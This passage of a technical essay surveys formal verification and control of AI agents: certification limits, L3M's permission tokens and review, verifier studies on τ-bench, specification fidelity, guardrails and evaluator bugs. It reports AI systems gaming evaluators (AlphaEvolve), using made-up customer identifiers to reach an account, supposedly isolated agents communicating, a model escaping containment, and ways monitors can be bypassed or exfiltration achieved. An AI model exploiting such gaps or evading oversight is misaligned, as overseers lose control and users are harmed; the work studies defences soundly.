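So far, the monitor has judged actions as the agent proposes them. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an agent that submits a whole program, which a gatekeeper must accept or reject before it runs. The theorem makes three assumptions:

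- The programs can express any computation and have no time limit.
- The rule concerns what a program visibly does, not how its code is written.
- Every verdict needs finite evidence that another program can check.

Under the approval rule, a program that simulates a computation and then sends an unapproved payment if the computation finishes is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. If every safe program had a certificate, a checker could run the computation and search for a certificate at the same time. One of the two would eventually succeed, so the checker could determine whether any computation finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every computation, so some safe programs have no certificate.

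The computation can be ordinary. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and make the payment if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Pérez-Acle asks separately whether a rulebook can cover all the permitted programs and whether one can cover all the forbidden ones. Under the approval rule, a gatekeeper can detect every forbidden program by running it until it makes the payment, but no rulebook can certify every permitted one. For the reply and secrecy rules, no rulebook can cover all of either group.

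Pérez-Acle also gives an exact condition, related to the Rice–Shapiro theorem, an extension of Rice's theorem. A rulebook can cover a whole group of programs exactly when a finite record of visible behaviour is enough to show that a program belongs to the group, and an algorithm can list all such records. For example, a finite record can show that a program has made an unapproved payment, but not that it never will.

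A gatekeeper can keep out every unsafe program by rejecting any program without a certificate, but the theorem implies that it will then reject some safe programs too. One example is a program that searches for its own certificate and makes a forbidden payment if it finds one. A certificate would make the program unsafe, so none can exist under a sound rulebook. The program therefore searches forever and never makes the payment, but the gatekeeper still has to reject it. Its code is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker.

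It would be a mistake to conclude that gatekeeping is useless. A company does not need to admit every safe program, only those that its work requires. Let $O$ be these programs and $P$ all the permitted ones. The gatekeeper needs a set $A$ that it can check, with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

For instance, if the company's refund programs all follow a few fixed templates, the gatekeeper can accept programs that match those templates and refuse everything else. Similarly, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, even though this excludes some safe ones.

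The gatekeeper can also avoid the prediction problem by checking actions while the program runs. To enforce the approval rule, a gate only has to block an unapproved payment if the program attempts one. It does not need to know in advance whether that will ever happen. Ray's gate can therefore enforce the rule exactly, although no rulebook can certify every program that obeys it.

A time limit makes the prediction possible in principle. But in the worst case, a checker that is always right must take about as long as running the program in a sandbox for the whole period.

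Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that the hard cases are rare unless someone writes a program to defeat the gatekeeper. In a test of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, sound checking methods settled 98.2% of cases for a rule against one forbidden operation and made no mistakes. For a secrecy rule, the same methods settled only 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification was known, and a cautious gatekeeper would have to refuse the rest. These tiny programs are a poor guide to what an AI agent would write.

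## Which of the solver's guarantees carry over to the agent?

A user who stops a branch-and-bound solver early keeps the best solution it has found and a proven limit on how much better any other could be. If the solver finishes, the user also knows that the search missed no better solution. An exact scaffold can give an agent's user some of these guarantees, but each changes when the system acts in the world, and several disappear.

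### Soundness: no forbidden action takes effect

A sound solver reports only correct answers. The nearest guarantee for an agent is that no forbidden action takes effect. This holds whatever the model proposes, provided that every action passes through the scaffold and that the scaffold's tests are exact. It is a weaker guarantee than the solver's, because a correct packing answers the user's question, while an agent can avoid forbidden actions by doing nothing.

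*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program from Amazon that runs language-model agents under such a guarantee. The program is written in Lean, so its developers can prove statements about the code that runs. Each agent has a *grant*, a record of its permissions that it cannot edit. When the agent starts, L3M turns the grant into *tokens*, and every tool needs the right token to work. A network token, for example, lists the hosts that the agent may contact. If the agent has no network token, L3M does not offer the model any tool for fetching web pages. A malicious document can change the model's tool requests but not the agent's tokens.

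Permissions narrow as agents delegate. An agent that wants a helper must request a grant for it, and L3M refuses any request that exceeds the agent's own grant. Branch and bound has a similar structure, since each case contains only solutions from the case it came from. Budgets, which L3M counts in calls to the model, follow the same pattern. If an agent with a limit of $p$ calls lends $c_i$ calls to each helper $i$ and has $p'$ left to use, then

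$$\sum_i c_i + p' \leq p.$$

If an agent has 100 calls and lends 30 to one helper and 50 to another, it has at most 20 left. Agents can also write new tools for themselves, but a new tool can use only the tokens already held by the agent that wrote it.

Eisenach and colleagues are unusually clear about what each proof covers:

| What they proved | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path that leads out of the agent's folders | The proof covers the text of the path, and L3M checks for links to other folders as it runs |
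| L3M creates a token only if the grant allows it | Checks on the source code, not a proof, prevent other code from forging tokens |
| A helper's permissions stay within those of the first agent in the tree, plus access to the branches and mailboxes of the agents between them | A person can widen a grant later |
| Helpers cannot spend more than their parent's budget | The proof covers one round of loans |
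| A tool that an agent writes uses only approved components | The proof covers components that the tool names directly and trusts the code that loads it |
| L3M can restore a file it has edited | The proof assumes that the version-control system Git returns the data it stored |

Eisenach and colleagues argue that these separate checks together confine the agent, but they have not proved it. The trusted base includes the Linux kernel, Git, Lean's compiler and the model supplier's interface, so it is much larger than that of a SAT proof checker. If a person grants an agent an unrestricted command line, the confinement argument no longer applies.

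### Completeness: a blocked agent may get stuck

A SAT solver learns from each conflict and searches the remaining assignments, whereas a blocked agent usually has only a refusal message to work from. The agent may find a permitted route, repeat the request or give up. If it gives up, the user cannot conclude that the task was impossible under the rules.

An agent can also reach a dead end through permitted steps. Suppose it cancels a customer's booking to make a better one, then learns that the new booking needs an approval it cannot get. A solver would return to the earlier choice, but the agent may be unable to restore the booking. Dantas and colleagues point out that a monitor that checks one action at a time cannot judge actions the agent has not proposed yet. In their survey, they found no system that offers guarantees over whole plans and can also handle plans an agent makes up as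 it goes.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do after a verifier blocks one of their actions. The study ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers by looking up and changing records. The agents used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest of three set-ups, every action ran as soon as the model proposed it. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and then, with a different prompt, acted as a verifier that could reject the proposed action. Only one of these verifiers had the company's rules in its prompt.

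In one episode, a customer asked for a full refund on a cheap ticket, saying they had bought it 10 hours earlier. The airline's records showed that more than 24 hours had passed, which ruled out a refund. The agent tried to issue the refund anyway, and the verifier rejected the action. The agent then explained the policy and transferred the customer to a person, which was the correct outcome.

Sah and colleagues report that agents rarely completed the task after a block, doing so in 21% of cases at best and almost never at worst. The table compares the simplest set-up with the one whose verifier had the rules. A success is safe if the agent completed the task without breaking a rule.

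| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues quote figures from this study of 94% of unsafe actions blocked and safe success mostly below 5%. The study's introduction and conclusion describe the 94% as a share of episodes, but its results section shows that it counts individual proposals.

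Dantas and colleagues cite the study as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success. The table does not support this, because safe success was already close to zero without a verifier and was the same or slightly higher with one. Recovery rates were low, but the models also failed most tasks when nothing blocked them. Across the two set-ups with a verifier, agents completed 18.7% of tasks in episodes with a rejection and no tool error, and 21.3% in episodes with neither. The near-zero recovery rate comes from the shop tasks, where GPT-OSS-20B's figure is based on only three safety rejections.

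The study also doesn't test an exact scaffold, because the verifier was itself a language model, and if it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the third one anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, so it had little effect on the totals. A gap in the verifier's instructions probably mattered more. Its instructions were to approve every search for a customer's identity, but 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop episodes involved made-up identifiers. In one episode without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system gave it access to an account. A verifier that followed its instructions would have approved that search.

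Ordinary code could close this gap by rejecting any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session. Sah and colleagues proposed this check but did not test it.

The set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the simplest set-up. The extra tokens came from planning and verification together, so verification alone would add fewer.

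The 28 episodes with three rejections in a row illustrate the contrast with a solver. The verifier gave the same reason each time, so the agent was repeating its mistake, and only one episode succeeded. Dantas and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few refusals in training. If a model makes an error at each step with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected errors over $T$ steps are normally about $T\varepsilon$. If each error leads to unfamiliar situations that cause more errors, the total can grow in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$. With a 1% error rate over 20 steps, these quantities are 0.2 and 4, ignoring constants. Dantas and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that no study in their survey has tested.

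Eisenach and colleagues provide better evidence of how much restrictions reduce a capable agent's performance. They ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. L3M solved 41.7% of tasks within three attempts when it had a command line and no review, and 27.0% when it had no command line, only tools whose effects it could undo or limit in advance. They conclude that the restricted agent can do about two-thirds of the work, but the number of successful attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18.

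Some of the lost completeness can be recovered when the work is reversible. L3M can start a new agent from any point in another agent's history, so several agents can try different approaches on separate copies of a project, and the user can keep the best result. This resembles a solver's search, except that the model has to generate the approaches and may never produce one that works.

### There is no optimality gap

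A solver can report an optimality gap because the relaxed problem gives a limit that no solution can beat. Nobody has a way to calculate such a limit for answering a complaint or fixing a program. Benchmarks such as τ-bench avoid the problem by comparing the final records with a correct version that people prepared in advance, but a deployed agent has no such version. Its success rate on past tasks is an average, so it does not indicate how well the agent handled the latest one.

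A solver may still provide an optimality gap for part of an agent's task. Suppose an agent books a trip for $860, and a solver proves that no itinerary meeting the user's stated requirements costs less than $800. The price gap is 60/860, or 7.0%. This figure doesn't reflect preferences the user left unstated, such as wanting a quiet hotel.

### Permitted actions can differ greatly in harm

A solver's user can usually accept any answer that passes the check. Every satisfying assignment makes the formula true, and two packings worth 21 are equally good by the stated objective, so a network can safely choose among them. The actions that a scaffold permits all follow its rules, but they can differ in every other way. For example, an agent with permission to edit a project's files can use it to fix a bug or to remove a password check.

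If $A(s)$ is the set of actions that the scaffold permits in situation $s$, and $H(a)$ is the harm that action $a$ would do, the scaffold guarantees only that

$$\text{harm} \leq \max_{a \in A(s)} H(a).$$

A well-behaved model will usually do much better than this limit, but an attacker who controls the model can aim for it. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker may choose all of the model's tool calls, and they accept that L3M then limits the damage without preventing it. For example, an agent allowed to read a secret key and upload code can copy the key into a file and upload the file without exceeding its permissions, and L3M cannot retrieve the key afterwards.

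Designers can reduce the worst case by dividing permissions between agents. In one of Eisenach and colleagues' examples, a private agent can read a company's source code but has no network access. It sends questions to a research agent that can search the web but cannot read the code. Let $S$ be the source code, $M$ all the messages from the private agent, $E$ everything the research agent sends out, and $Z$ what is already public. If the messages have a fixed total length of $k$ bytes, then

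$$I(S; E \mid Z) \leq I(S; M \mid Z) \leq 8k \text{ bits},$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. However much the research agent sends out, it can reveal no more about the code than it received.

This assumes that the agents have no other channel, such as the timing of their messages. L3M also does not yet enforce the limit. Even if it did, the amount of information is a poor measure of harm. Messages totalling 200 bytes can carry at most 1,600 bits, but that is enough for six 256-bit encryption keys.

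L3M can also limit what reaches an agent, much as CaMeL does. For example, a second agent with no permissions can read a public bug report and judge whether it describes a fault in a particular part of a program, answering only "yes", "no" or "unclear". The report's author then has little influence over the first agent, but a wrong "no" could still leave a serious fault in place.

### Backtracking depends on what the scaffold can undo

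A Sudoku solver can return to an earlier grid at any time, and L3M offers something similar for files. Before a tool changes a file, L3M saves the old contents in Git. If a user rewinds the agent to an earlier turn, L3M restores the files that its file tools have changed since then and resets the agent's branches. The saved contents last only until Git clears out unused data. L3M cannot undo the effects of a command or reverse anything that has left the computer, such as an uploaded file or a web request.

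L3M uses this distinction to decide which actions need review. An action runs without review if it is *tame*, meaning that L3M can undo it or a token limits its reach. Tame actions are therefore not always reversible or harmless. For example, uploading code to an approved address counts as tame, although L3M cannot take the code back.

Under the default settings, every other action goes through a review:

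1. A second language model reads the proposed action and the agent's reason for it, and judges whether it is safe. It may suggest a tame alternative.
2. The agent keeps its proposal, switches to another approach or withdraws.
3. If the agent keeps a proposal that the reviewer considers unsafe, it defends the proposal and the reviewer judges it again. A person decides only if they still disagree.

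On Terminal-Bench tasks, the reviewer eventually judged about 90% of command-line actions safe. The agent switched to tame tools in about 6% of cases and withdrew in another 2%. Only 2.4% of reviewed actions would have gone to a person for a decision. Review increased model calls per attempt by about 85% and tokens by about 50%, but did not measurably change the number of tasks solved.

This saves a lot of human attention, but people see only the actions on which two models disagree. If both models wrongly consider an irreversible deletion safe, it goes ahead without anyone seeing it. Eisenach and colleagues prove that an agent cannot skip the review, but not that the review reaches the right decision. Their tests used ordinary tasks and a preset answer in place of a person, so they measure the overhead of review but not how many harmful actions it would catch.

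Holding an action back, as KAIROS does, also keeps backtracking possible, because the scaffold can discard a payment or message it has not yet released.

### A log is not a certificate

A solver's certificate proves that its answer is correct. An agent's closest equivalent is a complete record of what it did. L3M logs the agent's messages, tool calls, results and permission changes. The agent cannot write to the log directly, and L3M only adds entries, so even a rewind leaves the earlier history in place. L3M also saves a record of each action before starting it, so no action can take effect unrecorded.

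L3M uses the log to work out what to show the model, so a person can reconstruct the conversation at any point. Reproducing a request to the model exactly also requires some short notes that L3M adds for each type of model but does not log. Replaying the log does not repeat the agent's actions or show what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Investigators can use the log to help find out why an agent sent a payment, but not to prove that the payment was right.

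Crashes are also harder to deal with for the agent. If a solver crashes, the user loses only time. If L3M crashes after requesting a payment but before recording the reply, the log shows that the payment started but not whether it went through. Retrying could pay the supplier twice, unless the payment service detects the duplicate.

### Stopping an agent can leave a job half done

A solver can be stopped safely after any step because its bounds are still valid, but an agent stopped partway through booking a trip may leave the user with a non-refundable flight and nowhere to stay.

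Stopping an agent also takes time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is one of several safeguards OpenAI announced in November 2026, which *Managing frontier AI risk* covers from training to public release. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system tells Control Room which job to stop, and that job's next request for model output is refused. The delay comes from stored authorisations, and OpenAI is working to remove it. If Control Room fails or is tampered with, all requests for model output are refused until Control Room is working again.

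Refusing by default is a sensible design, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. An agent that sends an email every five seconds could send seven more before the halt takes effect. A program that the agent has already started might keep running after the halt, because the system works by refusing requests to the model.

The 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic monitor triggers a stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that in a September 2026 incident, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the job ran for about another two and a half hours.

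An interruption does less harm if the agent works on a separate copy and the scaffold applies all the agent's changes in one step. When actions must take effect one at a time, their order matters. For example, an agent booking a trip could reserve a refundable hotel room before buying a non-refundable flight, so that being stopped between the two costs nothing.

The table summarises how each guarantee changes.

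| Solver's guarantee | Closest equivalent for an agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness: every reported answer is correct | No forbidden action takes effect | Yes, if every action passes through the scaffold and its tests are exact |
| Completeness: the search finds a solution if one exists | The agent finds a permitted way to do the task | No, it may repeat itself, give up or reach a dead end |
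| Optimality gap: a proven distance from the best | None for the agent's conduct as a whole | Only for parts of a task with a stated objective and a proven bound |
| Indifference: any accepted answer will do | Any permitted action obeys the rules | No, permitted actions can differ greatly in harm |
| Backtracking: the search can undo any choice | Undoing an action or discarding it before release | Only for effects that the scaffold can reverse or hold back |
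| Certificate: anyone can check the answer | A log of what the agent saw and did | Partly, since a log shows what happened but not whether it was right |
| Safe stopping: the bounds are always valid | Halting the agent's next step | Only if every intermediate state is acceptable or the scaffold can restore an earlier one |

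## When does a passed check give false assurance?

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list, and a model writes both the function and its specification. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order, and a verifier proves that the function always meets it. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list would pass too, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

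*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a collection of mismatched requests and specifications. The collection includes 182 pairs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. All 182 pass verification, because passing was a condition of inclusion in the underlying benchmark.

A user therefore needs to know whether the program satisfies the formal rule and whether the rule expresses what people meant. Shashank, who developed the Formal Context Protocol (FCP), calls the match between program and rule *conformance* and the match between rule and request *fidelity*. A solver can often decide conformance, but no program can decide fidelity, because the request is in ordinary language and has no formal meaning to compare with the rule. Still, a single example, such as the empty list, can show that a rule is wrong.

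### Eight ways to prove the wrong thing

Shashank lists eight situations in which a proof certifies a requirement falsely. FCP looks for evidence of each.

| Problem | Example | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule never applies, or nothing could break it | A rule about refunds above $10,000 holds in a shop that caps refunds at $500 | A proof that the rule's condition never occurs |
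| The proof assumes away some of the program's own behaviour | A proof that a program never pays twice assumes that it never sends a second payment | A reachable state in which no input satisfies the assumptions |
| The rule differs from what the author meant | The rule applies a $50 threshold before discounts, but the author meant after | A case that one independent reading allows and another forbids |
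| The requirements contradict each other | "Leave no temporary file" and "keep the temporary file if saving fails" | Inputs for which no output obeys every rule |
| The request leaves a result open | "Round to the nearest cent" does not settle what happens at exactly half a cent | Two permitted outputs for the same input |
| The rules are too weak to notice a change | A sorting rule requires the right order but not the original items | An altered program that still passes every rule |
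| The rule holds only while another component behaves well | Customers confirm their refunds only because the model happens to ask them | A violation that appears once the model may propose anything |
| A tool, or its model of the program, is wrong | A translator drops a condition before the solver receives the program | Two solvers that disagree, or a simulation that does not match |

Only the third problem, a rule that differs from what the author meant, needs a person to decide it. FCP gives the request to two language models, called *formalisers*, which translate it into formal rules without seeing the program or each other's work. If their rules differ, a solver looks for a simple case that one allows and the other forbids, and the author decides whether it should be allowed. If the rules agree, both may still be wrong.

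### Trusting rules that a model wrote

Shashank tested this on four small hardware designs, including a queue and an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared connection. Two Claude Sonnet formalisers worked on each design. All 98 of their formalisations were well-formed, but only 44 (45%) meant the same as Shashank's reference version. The others differed in their timing, conditions or how they resolved a conflict in the request.

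Shashank then checked the formalisers' rules against faulty versions of the hardware, which violated requirements in 244 cases. A user who trusted each formaliser's own rules would have certified 56 of these violations (23%), while FCP certified none.

In one of the faulty formalisations, the request required senders not to add items to a full queue. The formaliser turned this requirement into an assumption, so the proofs covered only senders that obeyed it. As a result, two of the formalisation's rules never applied.

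FCP avoids false certification by sending most requirements to a person. The table compares some of the acceptance rules that Shashank tried.

| A requirement passes without review if | Accepted on the reference designs | Violations certified on faulty designs |
|---|---|---|
| The formaliser's own rule holds | 92 of 104 | 56 of 244 |
| Both formalisers' rules hold | 77 of 104 | 10 of 244 |
| The two rules are equivalent whenever all other requirements hold, and the design meets those too | 31 of 104 | 0 of 244 |
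| The two rules are equivalent in every situation | 7 of 104 | 0 of 244 |

Even on the reference designs, FCP's usual standard (the third row) left 73 of 104 readings for review. The increase from 7 to 31 came entirely from one of the four designs. The zeros are encouraging, but Shashank chose the planted defects, and a model from the same family as the formalisers helped write the reference versions.

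### Two rules that conflict at $50

In a second study, three Claude models each wrote a function that calculates the cost of an order. Orders under $50 pay $4.99 for shipping, and larger orders ship free. Another rule forbids the total charge to fall when a customer adds items. With no discount, the totals on either side of the threshold are

$$49.99 + 4.99 = 54.98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 50.00 + 0 = 50.00.$$

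Adding one cent's worth of goods lowers the charge by $4.98, so no function can obey both rules. The models resolved the conflict in different ways:

| Model | Behaviour near $50 | Rule it breaks | Own tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Adds $4.98 shipping to a $50.00 order | Shipping | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Lets the total fall from $54.98 to $50.00 | Adding items never lowers the charge | 196 |
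| Claude Opus 5.5 | Adds only 2 cents shipping to a $49.98 order | Shipping | 745 |

All three models mentioned the conflict in their replies, but each then wrote tests that matched its own solution. A user who looked only at the test results would have seen three successes and missed the conflict.

FCP found the pair of orders on which the rules conflict in 17 to 65 seconds, before any code existed. The author still had to decide which rule to drop, whether the $50 threshold applies before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent. For example, a member's 10% discount on a 5-cent order leaves 4.5 cents. If the author allows the charge to fall at the $50 threshold, FCP can certify that Sonnet's function meets all eight remaining requirements.

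Nine more programming tasks also contained planted conflicts. Over all ten tasks, trusting the models' own tests meant certifying all 33 violations, while FCP certified three. The conflicts forced every program to break a rule, so the 33 out of 33 does not show how often passing tests mislead people on ordinary requests.

The models' agreement with each other is more informative. In each of the nine further tasks, all three resolved the conflict the same way. For instance, one request was for a program that would keep retrying a payment until it succeeded but also make at most three attempts, and all three models wrote programs that stopped after three. In eight tasks, their programs gave identical results on every input Shashank tested, so comparing them would not have revealed the conflict.

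It is less clear that FCP finds more flaws than a model that just asks questions. Shashank tried it on short programming problems that other researchers had made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. FCP asked a question backed by a solver's result on 34 of the 53 problems for which it completed a review. The same model without these tools, told to ask before coding, raised questions about 56 of 60. FCP's questions have the advantage of including a concrete case, but it did not detect more flaws on problems this short.

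### When independent readings agree and are wrong

The three violations that FCP certified all came from a gift-card task. A card may hold at most $500, and a load of $100 or more earns a $5 bonus. The program must reject any load that would take the card over the limit. If a customer loads $495.01 onto an empty card, the rules, read literally, require the program to accept the load because it is under $500. The bonus then raises the balance to $500.01.

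Both formalisers and all three programming models counted the bonus towards the limit and rejected the load. This choice was sensible but hid the conflict, because the request does not specify whether the bonus counts. Another model had flagged the wording of the $500 limit as ambiguous before the formalisers started, so FCP left that requirement open. The same ambiguity affects which loads the program must accept, but that requirement was not flagged, and FCP certified all three programs on it.

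More thorough proofs would not have helped. Shashank later proved that the programs met both formalisers' rules for every sequence of calls, but both sets of rules were based on the same misreading, so the proof only confirmed that the programs matched it.

To fix this, Shashank added another formaliser and told it to adopt the interpretation the others had not chosen. If a requirement changes meaning under this *variant reading*, it goes to the author. Across the ten tasks, this removed the three false certifications but also held back 12 of 87 correct ones. A refined rule held back only three. Shashank designed both rules after seeing the failure, so they still need testing on new tasks. They also depend on someone first noticing that a phrase is ambiguous.

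Both formalisers made the same mistake in two other tasks. In the arbiter task, they interpreted a sentence about taking turns as an instruction to shift the priority order by one place. In a file-saving task, they left out the requirement to move data out of Python's memory buffer before asking the operating system to write it to disk. A version that skips this step can lose data in a power cut, yet it passed every model's tests and both formalisers' rules.

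Disagreement between formalisers was a much more reliable signal than agreement. In the hardware study, all 45 disagreements exposed a real error, while 2 of the 11 agreements were wrong.

### How accurately do models translate requirements?

Dantas and colleagues call translation the main bottleneck in verifying agents. Their range of 24.8% to 34.2% for correct translations comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). In this benchmark, models translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks or moving balls between rooms, into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A program then converts each answer and the reference answer into graphs of objects and facts, fills in facts that the goal leaves implicit, and checks whether the graphs match.

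GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote a solvable planning problem 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% of its answers described the right task. Gemma 2 27B, also from 2024, reached 34.2% after training on examples from the benchmark. Zuo and colleagues found that many errors came from adding object types that the supplied version of the task did not use, so part of the low score reflects the wrong PDDL conventions rather than misunderstanding of the English.

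Newer models do far better on these tasks. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested them on about 60 Planetarium problems and on 60 harder problems that involved time or quantities. Each model could revise its answer twice. The pipeline accepted an answer if a planner could solve it and another language model judged it faithful to the description. The table shows the results for prompts with one worked example.

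| Model | Planetarium: right meaning | Harder problems: accepted | Harder problems: match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.7% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 21.7% |

The old range is therefore out of date for simple tasks. Whether it is also out of date for harder problems is less clear, because the last column counts only answers with the same structure as the reference, and an answer with a different structure can sometimes describe the same task. The true accuracy may be anywhere between the values in the last two columns, or above the acceptance rate if the judging model rejected correct answers.

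Results on informal language are also good. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals written by video game testers. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%. But if a company used the best model to write 100 safety rules and it did equally well, about four would be wrong, and a proof checker could not identify them.

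A model can translate a request into a formal specification less accurately when it also sees the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models that wrote specifications from both a request and existing code. When the code was wrong, the specifications could be too weak, copy the code's mistake or fail to expose the mismatch between the code and the request. This supports Shashank's decision not to show the program to the formalisers.

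### Can another model catch the mistake?

A model given the request "sort a list" may interpret an incomplete specification as a full description of sorting. Amster and colleagues therefore use one model to translate the specification into English without being given the request, and a second to compare that translation with the request.

In one example, the request is to remove the front element of a list. The specification instead keeps every element from the first to the second-last, so the blind translation describes removing the last element, which makes the mistake easy to spot.

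Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. A single model that saw both the request and the specification scored 80% to 84%, depending on the language, and the two-step method scored 88% to 93%. Part of the difference came from better instructions, since a single model given the two-step method's list of harmless rewrites and typical errors scored 83% to 89%.

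The two-step method caught 88.4% of the faulty Lean specifications, while the single model with better instructions caught 95.9%. The two-step method still did better overall because it raised fewer false alarms. But the single model could be the better choice for a safety rule, where a missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm.

Other model judges have done worse. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with only 13. Shashank used Claude Opus to judge three emails written to a prompt that required a greeting, three features, a benefit for each feature and a body of under seven sentences. If the greeting counts as part of the body, the required content adds up to seven sentences, so no email can meet every requirement. Opus did not count the greeting as part of the body, passed every email on every instruction and did not mention the other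 reading.

### What a "provably secure" guardrail assumes

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that turns each proposed action into a logical formula. A solver combines this formula with the current state and the safety rules, and blocks the action if they contradict each other. Suppose an agent may send at most $500 a day and has already sent $300 today. If it proposes another $250, the formula gives a new total of $550, which contradicts the rule, so the solver blocks the payment.

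The main theorem states that the system can never reach a state that breaks the rules. As with the braking vehicle, the proof shows that each permitted action leads from one safe state to another. This step assumes *structured intent fidelity*, which means that the real action does exactly what its formula describes and has no effects outside the model.

If the agent proposes $200 instead, the formula gives a total of exactly $500, and the solver permits it. But if the bank adds a $5 fee that the formula omits, the real total is $505. The theorem is still valid, but it assumes that the formula includes every charge.

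Even with the fee included as an unknown, the monitor could permit a payment that breaks the limit. The solver only checks whether the action and the rules can all be satisfied at once, so it could set the fee to zero and the payment would pass. A sound monitor would have to show that no possible fee breaks the limit, or use a formula that determines the fee exactly.

The monitor stopped every attack in two small scenarios, but Wu and colleagues present these as illustrations of the mechanism, not as estimates of its reliability. The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests because, as they acknowledge, the guarantee depends on faithful translation and an agent could exploit any danger that nobody wrote a rule for.

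A check can pass unsafe actions if its rules are incomplete. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) inserted unsafe file operations into an agent's proposals. A monitor with Lean-checked conditions blocked 67% of them and a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%, both far below the study's target of 95%. Lean had checked the stated conditions correctly, but they did not cover every attack. The monitor's log showed which conditions needed extending.

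### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

Even when the specification is correct, a passed check can give false assurance if another part of the trusted base is wrong. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled random programs with several compilers, compared the results and found more than 325 bugs. One compiler, CompCert, produced faulty code at first even though its developers had proved that its main steps preserve a program's meaning. The errors came from parts that the proof did not cover and from an incomplete description of the processor. The researchers found no wrong code in a later version after about six years of processor time.

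Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, and most were where verified code met unverified code. A testing tool aimed at these places detected 13 of the 16.

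Both studies show that verification worked where it applied. They also suggest testing the unverified parts of an agent's scaffold, because the code that reads a tool call or carries out a payment may contain a mistake even if the decision rules are proved correct.

An early version of FCP combined the two formalisers' assumptions before comparing their rules, and as a result certified four violated hardware requirements. Later, a separate definition of FCP's rule language in Lean exposed three defects in its compiler. Because of such errors, Shashank uses separate tools to check each other, much as SAT solvers use an independent proof checker. In the programming study, a second solver confirmed all 1,528 proofs that Shashank gave it.

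### Optimisers that find a checker's mistakes

A system that searches for high scores can find and keep using a rare bug in a checker that random testing may never reach. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the mathematical problem. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere.

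For example, suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. The function

$$f(x) = x(x-1)$$

passes every test, because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive at every other whole number. But at $x = 0.5$ it equals $-0.25$. An evaluator can avoid this error by proving a lower bound over each whole interval.

Even a small error rate matters when a system tries many candidates. If an evaluator wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 100,000, a search through a million bad candidates will produce ten false successes on average. If the same error inflates their scores, the search will rank them above valid solutions. A second evaluator not used in the search gives better evidence, because the search has not selected for its errors.

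AI systems that are assumed to be separate can also fail to be. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during a July evaluation. Shashank's formalisers had separate workspaces and instructions to work alone, but no sandbox enforced the separation.

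## Can the approach extend to AI acting in the open world?

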